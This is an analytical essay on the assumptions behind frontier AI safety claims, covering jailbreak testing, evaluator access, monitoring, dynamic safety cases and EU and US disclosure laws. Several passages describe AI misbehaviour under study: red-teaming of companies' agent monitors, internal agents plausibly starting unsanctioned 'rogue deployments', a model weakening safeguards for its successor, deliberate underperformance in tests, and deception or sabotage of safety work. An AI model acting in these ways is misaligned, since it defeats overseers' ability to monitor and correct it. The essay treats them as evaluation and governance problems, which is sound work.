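For jailbreaks, the measure is the smallest performance loss, because an attacker can choose the jailbreak that degrades the model least. Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7% on average, so a safety case for it that assumed a 25% loss would already have failed.

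No test can confirm the assumption that elicitation brought out a model's full capabilities. If a second team with ten times the budget gets the same score as the first, both teams may have missed the same technique, or the model may have held back both times. Matching scores are evidence only about the methods the testers tried.

The warning level should leave enough time to act before the assumption fails. For example, if a developer needs two weeks to repair a filter, an alarm that goes off on the day somebody publishes a jailbreak is of little use.

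Choosing the response in advance helps only if the developer sticks to it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached red lines. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. That condition may be sensible, but it means the original pledge protected the public less than it seemed to. Less disruptive responses, such as capping attempts, are probably easier to keep to than a pause. Developers should also publish any change to a response and the reason for it, so that outsiders can see whether the change came before or after the bad result.

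### What testers need

Each row of tests in the table needs a different kind of access. Running 1,000 attempts on each of 200 requests takes 200,000 queries, which an ordinary account's limits would probably block. Measuring how much jailbreaks reduce the model's performance requires a version without safeguards for comparison. Testing elicitation properly requires permission to retrain the model. All of these tests are more effective if the testers know how the defenses work.

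In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they get. They found that evaluators often had little time. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they have little chance to relax assumptions one by one. During a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one they tested.

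Evaluators also need information to interpret their results. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance is better than nothing, but readers can't tell from it how extensive the internal tests were.

Access improved in 2026. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. However, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

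METR had more editorial freedom in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each company provided its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored them. No company could veto the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

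Anthropic went further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian news report, quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

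Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. SE Gyges (2026) had already rejected that comparison in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses these ties, and it shares a research center with some AI company employees.

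The lack of authority matters most for the last step of the procedure. METR can test an assumption and publish the result, but it can't make Anthropic carry out the promised response, whereas a bank examiner can call on a regulator's legal powers. METR reports on its *Updates* page that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so its staffing may improve, but more money won't make its access harder to revoke.

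Access also creates security risks, because evaluators who can switch off a model's safeguards could misuse it or leak a way around them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk with temporary accounts, on-site work and interfaces that keep the model's weights on the company's servers. In 2026, attackers targeted the evaluator METR, stealing one of its access keys for public models and later probing its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

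Researchers without a contract need legal protection as well. Trying to jailbreak a model often violates the provider's terms of use, so researchers may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. A provider can reduce this risk by promising in writing not to act against people who test in good faith and report what they find.

### Watching for failure after release

An assumption that was true at release can become false later. Makers of automated vehicles watch for this with safety performance indicators, which the US safety standard UL 4600 recommends. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. For instance, if the claim is that a car detects pedestrians early enough to stop, the operator could count late detections per thousand kilometers. A rate above the threshold would cast doubt on the claim even if the car had never hit anyone.

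*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, holds that the safety argument should remain valid for as long as the vehicles are in use. An operator therefore has to update the argument when an indicator crosses its threshold, before the risk becomes unreasonable. New laws, standards and safety mechanisms can also prompt an update, but data from the road is the main source of updates.

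An AI developer could monitor the measures in the table by tracking the highest number of attempts by any group of linked accounts, the accuracy loss from each newly discovered jailbreak, and the best score that anyone outside the company reports. For an open-weight model, the developer would have to rely on outside reports, because it can't see what people do with their copies.

Even a closed model's operator sees only what its monitors detect. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each successful jailbreak, it has about a 5% chance of missing 28 in a row. A month without alarms is therefore weak evidence unless the operator knows what share of jailbreaks the monitor catches. Testers can estimate that share by planting their own jailbreaks, and tests of other monitors suggest that this is worth doing. In 2026, outside testers spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring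 of its internal AI agents and three weeks attacking OpenAI's. METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

### Dynamic safety cases

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases" for the most advanced AI systems. A developer would link safety performance indicators to an argument that software can partly check. When the system changes or an indicator crosses its threshold, the software would flag the claims that need revision.

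*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes updating the confidence in each claim automatically as data come in. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. In a common version, r observations in favor of the claim and s against it give

> b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

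If a filter passes all of its first 98 checks, belief is 0.98 and uncertainty is 0.02. If it then fails 10 of the next 100, belief falls to 0.94, disbelief rises to 0.05 and uncertainty falls to 0.01. The developer can link levels of belief to actions such as collecting more data, retraining the system or slowing its release. Regulators could then review periodic summaries and a record of each decision instead of a live stream of data.

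Simple counting also responds slowly to change. In the example, the filter failed 10% of its latest checks, but belief fell by only 0.04 because the earlier successes still count in full. If an attacker has just found a new method, those successes are weak evidence of how well the filter works now, so recent results should get more weight.

Dynamic safety cases will be hard to run for frontier AI. Lee and colleagues cite the volume of live data, the computation needed to revise an argument whenever the system's behavior changes, and the lack of common standards and tools. Even if software recalculates the numbers, a person still has to notice when the argument omits a type of attacker.

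Research on updating safety cases has also been slow. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues called for work on when and how developers should update safety cases after release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) still found that the literature on safety cases for AI alignment left out the rest of a system's life. It cites safety engineer Tim Kelly's older complaint about "shelf-ware", meaning safety cases that companies write and then ignore.

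A simpler option is to repeat a broad review at regular intervals. METR designed its pilot this way, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. The pilot covered each company's current internal models instead of waiting for a public release. Periodic reviews catch new jailbreaks more slowly than live indicators do, but they let people question the argument itself.

### When should a claim expire?

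A safety claim needs expiry conditions, which specify when people should stop relying on it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends stating the model versions, uses and levels of ability for which the safety case holds. The developer should also list events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in ability or news of a new threat. It should update its risk estimate when near misses or strange behavior occur during use.

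METR's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how such conditions can work. METR had earlier judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain risks, including automated AI research. When the new model arrived, METR checked that it was an incremental improvement and found no changes to its tools, design or training incentives that would be critical for those risks. METR also estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

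That range is wide enough to affect an expiry date. If a claim holds only while the time horizon stays below L, the horizon is now x, and it doubles every m months, the claim lasts for

> m × log₂(L/x) months.

Suppose, for illustration, that L is 1,400 minutes and m is 4. METR's central estimate gives about 12 months, but the top of its range gives 8. If the doubling time falls to 2 months, the 8 months shrink to 4. The developer should calculate the date from the top of the range and bring it forward if progress speeds up.

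### Arguing the opposite case

Expiry conditions and indicators cover only the problems somebody anticipated. To look for others, reviewers can build a counter-case, the best argument they can make that the system is unsafe. Unlike a single defeater, it links several doubts to evidence and to a conclusion the developer has to answer.

DeepMind's reviewers brainstormed possible counter-cases and developed the three most promising. In one, they argue that DeepMind's tests can't establish that the model lacks stealth and situational awareness. In another, they dispute the comparison between a model and an employee. Copies of a model can work faster than people, produce more than anyone can check and all make the same mistake, and tired or hurried people may approve the work without checking it properly. In the third, they argue that product tests aren't enough without evidence about how the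 company itself works. Aviation and nuclear regulators, for example, don't accept product tests alone.

The same method can find gaps in the table above. One counter-case to the assumption of 100 attempts is an attacker who practices on an open-weight model, finds an attack that works, and then uses it on the protected model in three attempts. The logs would show nothing unusual. CAISI found that attacks on weaker models were less likely to work on stronger ones than the reverse, which is some evidence against this counter-case. The developer could settle the matter for its own model by testing attacks developed elsewhere.

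The value of a counter-case depends on the evidence for each step and on whether the developer has a good answer. It doesn't prove on its own that a system is unsafe, because a clever reviewer can tell an alarming story about almost anything. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend that developers bring in outside "safety-case red-teamers" to look for flaws in the safety argument. They suggest prioritizing doubts by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve.

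### What testing can't reach

Nobody can relax an assumption that nobody has noticed, and even counter-cases and varied teams of testers may miss an unusual attacker.

Trials also cannot rule out rare failures. Roughly 300,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate below one in 100,000, but a billion uses could still produce up to 10,000 failures. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the developer would need far more trials than anyone can run, or some other kind of evidence.

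Developers can't test a model before it exists, and testing it once it does may not be enough. DeepMind's reviewers describe how today's model could weaken the safeguards its successor will face. It might do this deliberately, or staff might come to rely on it so heavily that they stop checking its work. Testing only the new model could miss these weakened safeguards.

### Safety margins and limits on use

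When engineers can't predict the exact load on a bridge, they build it to carry more than they expect. An AI developer can similarly test a filter against 1,000 attempts and claim that it withstands only 100. This margin covers an attacker who makes more attempts than expected. Even a larger margin wouldn't cover a danger that comes from something the test didn't vary, such as a better method of attack.

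DeepMind leaves a margin between its alert threshold and the dangerous level of ability. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the dangerous level. The margin can replace tests during that period only if the models' abilities grow by less than the margin, and DeepMind would need evidence about the rate of growth to know whether they do.

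Limits on use can be a better substitute because the operator controls them and doesn't have to assume how people will behave. For example, the operator can block any attempt after the 100th instead of assuming that attackers will stop there. The claim then depends on attackers being unable to get around the cap with extra accounts, which testers can check by trying to open some. Offering the model only to vetted customers also reduces the number of possible attackers, if the vetting works.

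Limits on public use don't protect against a model that could cause harm inside the company. METR concluded from its pilot that in February and March 2026, internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR also concluded that the agents couldn't make such deployments highly robust, but expected this to change substantially within months. So a company that delays a release because it can't test its assumptions about attackers still has to test its assumptions about its own staff, monitors and agents.

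## What do laws and official standards require developers to disclose?

Developers test their assumptions and invite counter-cases mostly by choice. But the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require the largest developers to disclose some of what their safety claims depend on. New York's RAISE Act will add similar requirements on January 1, 2027.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the details. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter.

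A company that has signed the Code must normally give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts such a model on the market. The report must include "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". It must also state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification" would "no longer hold". Neither state law contains anything like this second requirement.

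The duty would have mattered for Anthropic's 2026 sabotage report. METR found that the report had dropped the previous year's condition that no other major developer was using Claude on a large scale. Under the Code, a company that knows its argument depends on such a condition has to tell the AI Office about it.

The company must update its report if one of the stated conditions occurs, if the model gains new tools or more computing power per answer, if people start using it in materially different ways, or if new findings undermine the original tests. When the company itself makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed.

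The report must also explain "uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used" and built into other software. It must describe the versions on offer and how their safeguards differ. Testers must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model. The company must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed some of the model's capabilities or someone gets around its safeguards.

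The Code requires companies to say which attackers their security is meant to stop from stealing a model, including outside groups without state backing. Samwald and colleagues define such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with no prior access to the company. That description is precise enough for a reader to check a claim against it, but the Code has no comparable profile for someone who jailbreaks the model.

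Another weakness is that each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It has to justify them, but its risk estimate can be as loose as "moderate". The public also sees much less than the AI Office does. A company has to publish a summary of the Model Report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and it may remove sensitive details. A customer may therefore never learn the conditions under which the justification fails.

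### Who has to follow the Code?

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't listed. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the AI Act's requirements, and it has to show the Commission that it does so in some other adequate way.

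The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, came into force on July 27. It postponed parts of the Act, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission now decides whether a code of practice is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of a board of member states. Previously, the AI Office and the board made that assessment together.

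CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the AI Office also now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider, or a related one, makes both, with exceptions where a specialist regulator already supervises the product. This change may matter more for the scope of safety claims than the previous one, because a single authority can examine both a model and the assistant built around it. That helps when a claim about the model depends on the assistant's filters or tools.

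### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

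The law specifies the harm more precisely than many safety cases do. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

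Information doesn't count towards this risk if people can already find it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. So, at least for this purpose, a developer that claims to add no risk can't use a rival's open-weight model as its baseline, even if that model gives the same answer.

Developers have to disclose much less about their test conditions. For instance, they must list the languages a model supports but not the ones they tested it in. A developer could list fifty languages even if it ran every safety test in English. Gaikwad's experiment shows why the difference matters.

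The provision most directly relevant to exaggerated safety claims bars developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable given the circumstances.

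This wording doesn't make clear whether a true statement becomes misleading when it omits the conditions under which it holds. Suppose a developer tests its model only on novices' questions, then announces that the model won't help anyone make a weapon. The attorney general could call the announcement misleading, and the developer could reply that it was reasonable because competitors test the same way.

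A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that the ban gives companies a reason not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. That seems a real danger for interviews and blog posts. Large developers must still publish summaries of their assessments, but they can keep those summaries short.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft would have required audits starting in 2030, according to a California Assembly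 committee analysis, but the final law does not include that requirement.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53 word for word, including its ban on misleading statements and its good-faith exception.

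California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" topics such as thresholds and outside assessment, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. New York's wording should make a vague answer harder to defend. New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and raises penalties to $3 million for repeat violations.

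Large developers must also file a "disclosure statement" with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, but it covers ownership and contact details, not safety. The act also provides for rulemaking, so New York may be able to require more disclosure without passing another law.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

NIST has written more specific advice than either state has. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a second draft from January 2025, advises developers to identify who might misuse a model and how before they measure the risk. *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a draft from January 2026, covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the result. It advises evaluators to decide first what they want to measure.

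Following NIST's guidance is voluntary, but it could still affect what developers have to disclose, because both state laws require frameworks to cover how the developer uses national standards. A company that ignores the guidance may have to address that in its framework.

### A detector that was mostly a guess

Consumer law can already apply to claims that are broader than their evidence. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, which is close to chance.

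The main problem was the scope of the training data. According to the FTC, Workado told customers that it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model had only been trained to classify academic writing. A publisher checking blog posts therefore had much less reason to believe the 98% accuracy claim than a teacher checking essays.

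Workado settled, and the order became final that August. It allows the company to make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and it requires the company to keep that evidence.

The same reasoning could apply to a claim that a chatbot resists jailbreaks, but the case would be harder to prove. Anyone can run a detector on a few thousand labeled texts and count the mistakes. Whether a jailbreak succeeds depends on who is trying and for how long, so if the company never specified an attacker, the two sides might never agree on a fair test.

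### An argument over OpenAI's framework

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had breached SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in computer security under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that at that level the framework required safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

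OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. On its reading, a model needs those safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The two readings are:

> Midas Project: High cyber capability → safeguards required.
> OpenAI: High cyber capability *and* long-range autonomy → safeguards required.

OpenAI said that the model hadn't shown long-range autonomy on proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Its defense therefore depended on the claim that the model lacked the ability, as well as on its interpretation of the text. The Midas Project disputed that claim too, pointing to the model's strong results on tests of autonomous work.

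OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office, the only body that can sue, would not confirm or deny an investigation when *Fortune* asked.

OpenAI's reading has some basis, since a model that can't act on its own for long has fewer chances to do harm through its own aims. But if that was the intended rule, the company could have amended its framework before the release. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the law penalizes companies for breaking commitments they wrote themselves, it awkwardly rewards them for writing commitments that are hard to break.

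### How clear are the companies' frameworks?

Most companies' safety frameworks would be hard to violate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention it, 50% for moderate detail with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary commitment. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". The overall score gives equal weight to how companies identify, analyze, treat and govern risk.

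Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer on every criterion would get 54%, so much of the shortfall doesn't depend on new science. Several of the criteria bear on whether companies state their assumptions:

| What a framework should contain | Result |
|---|---|
| Reasons for leaving out a type of risk | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% |
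| A way to find types of risk nobody has listed | All scored 10% or less |
| The amount of risk the company will accept | All scored below 25% |
| A model of how each risk could lead to harm | Meta 41%, xAI 31%, the rest 4–29% |

Cohere scored lowest, but its framework explicitly excludes risks from autonomous models, on the grounds that studies of these risks lack mature methods. Critics can dispute that reason, which they couldn't do if the framework had not mentioned autonomy.

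The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do or whether it works. A company can score well for having a threshold even if the threshold is badly chosen. Scoring also took judgment, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the researchers assessed. Still, the researchers' broader conclusion fits the OpenAI dispute. The frameworks use so much discretionary language that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

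Developers can drop even exact commitments. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, removed them. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

### Should development stop if nobody can justify the assumptions?

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to go much further. Developers that rely on evaluations would have to publish and justify their assumptions, leaving out anything that would alert attackers to new methods. Outside experts would review the justifications. If a developer didn't list its assumptions, or the experts found its justifications inadequate, regulation could require development to stop. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

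One objection is that this would stop nearly all frontier development. Barnett and Thiergart themselves judge that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, especially for systems that might cause harm on their own initiative. An argument with many independent assumptions also needs each to be almost certain, and few claims about AI come close to that.

Barnett and Thiergart could accept this consequence. They would say that if developers can't show that a system is safe, the lack of evidence is a reason to wait. Whether that is right depends on how bad the harm could be and on the downsides of a halt, including delayed benefits and the chance that developers elsewhere carry on. For a risk of mass casualties, demanding strong evidence seems reasonable to me only in proportion to the risk, and a weaker response than a halt, such as limiting who can use a model, may often be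 enough.

The proposal could also discourage candor, because each assumption a developer lists gives reviewers something else to reject. To counter this, reviewers would need the power to add assumptions the developer left out.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice already promise to proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. The main difference from Barnett and Thiergart's proposal is that the developer makes this judgment itself, instead of having outside experts judge its justifications.

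Mandatory outside testing would help with the problem ARI identified in California's law, since regulators would no longer have to wait for a whistleblower. But an outside test can be as narrow as a company's own, so the law would also have to specify what testers must report about the attackers, settings and model versions they covered.

### What no rule yet requires

The table compares the parts of a complete safety claim with what developers must disclose under the Code and the two state laws.

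| Part of the claim | EU Code, to the AI Office | California and New York, to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Scenarios for misuse, in as much detail as is "appropriate"; named types of attacker for theft | Nothing specific |
| System | Each model version and how its safeguards differ | A new report for each new or substantially modified model |
| Setting | Expected uses, and assumptions about use and integration | Intended uses, restrictions and supported languages |
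| Period | Foreseeable conditions that would end the justification | No expiry conditions |
| Harm | Four listed risks, plus any others the company identifies | Catastrophic risk, as the law defines it |
| Level | An estimate of probability and severity, in numbers or words | Thresholds that the developer chooses |

The largest gap is that a developer doesn't have to disclose how much skill, money or time an attacker would need to defeat its safeguards against misuse, or how many attempts it allowed attackers in its tests. Without those details, readers can't judge what a low attack success rate shows about the safeguards.

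None of the three texts requires a full list of the assumptions behind a company's safety argument. The Code covers some of them, such as how people will use the model, and it requires companies to reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. But a company doesn't have to state the assumption that the model performed as well as it could in tests, or say what finding would refute it.

Developers also do not have to put the main conditions next to the headline. Bans on misleading statements may discourage the worst omissions, but a company can easily publish its assumptions in one document and leave them out of another, as Microsoft's announcement about Windows 2000 shows.

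The EU could narrow one of these gaps without asking developers for any new information. Companies already have to tell the AI Office the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. The Commission could seek a change to the Code that would require them to publish those conditions too, except any that would help an attacker.
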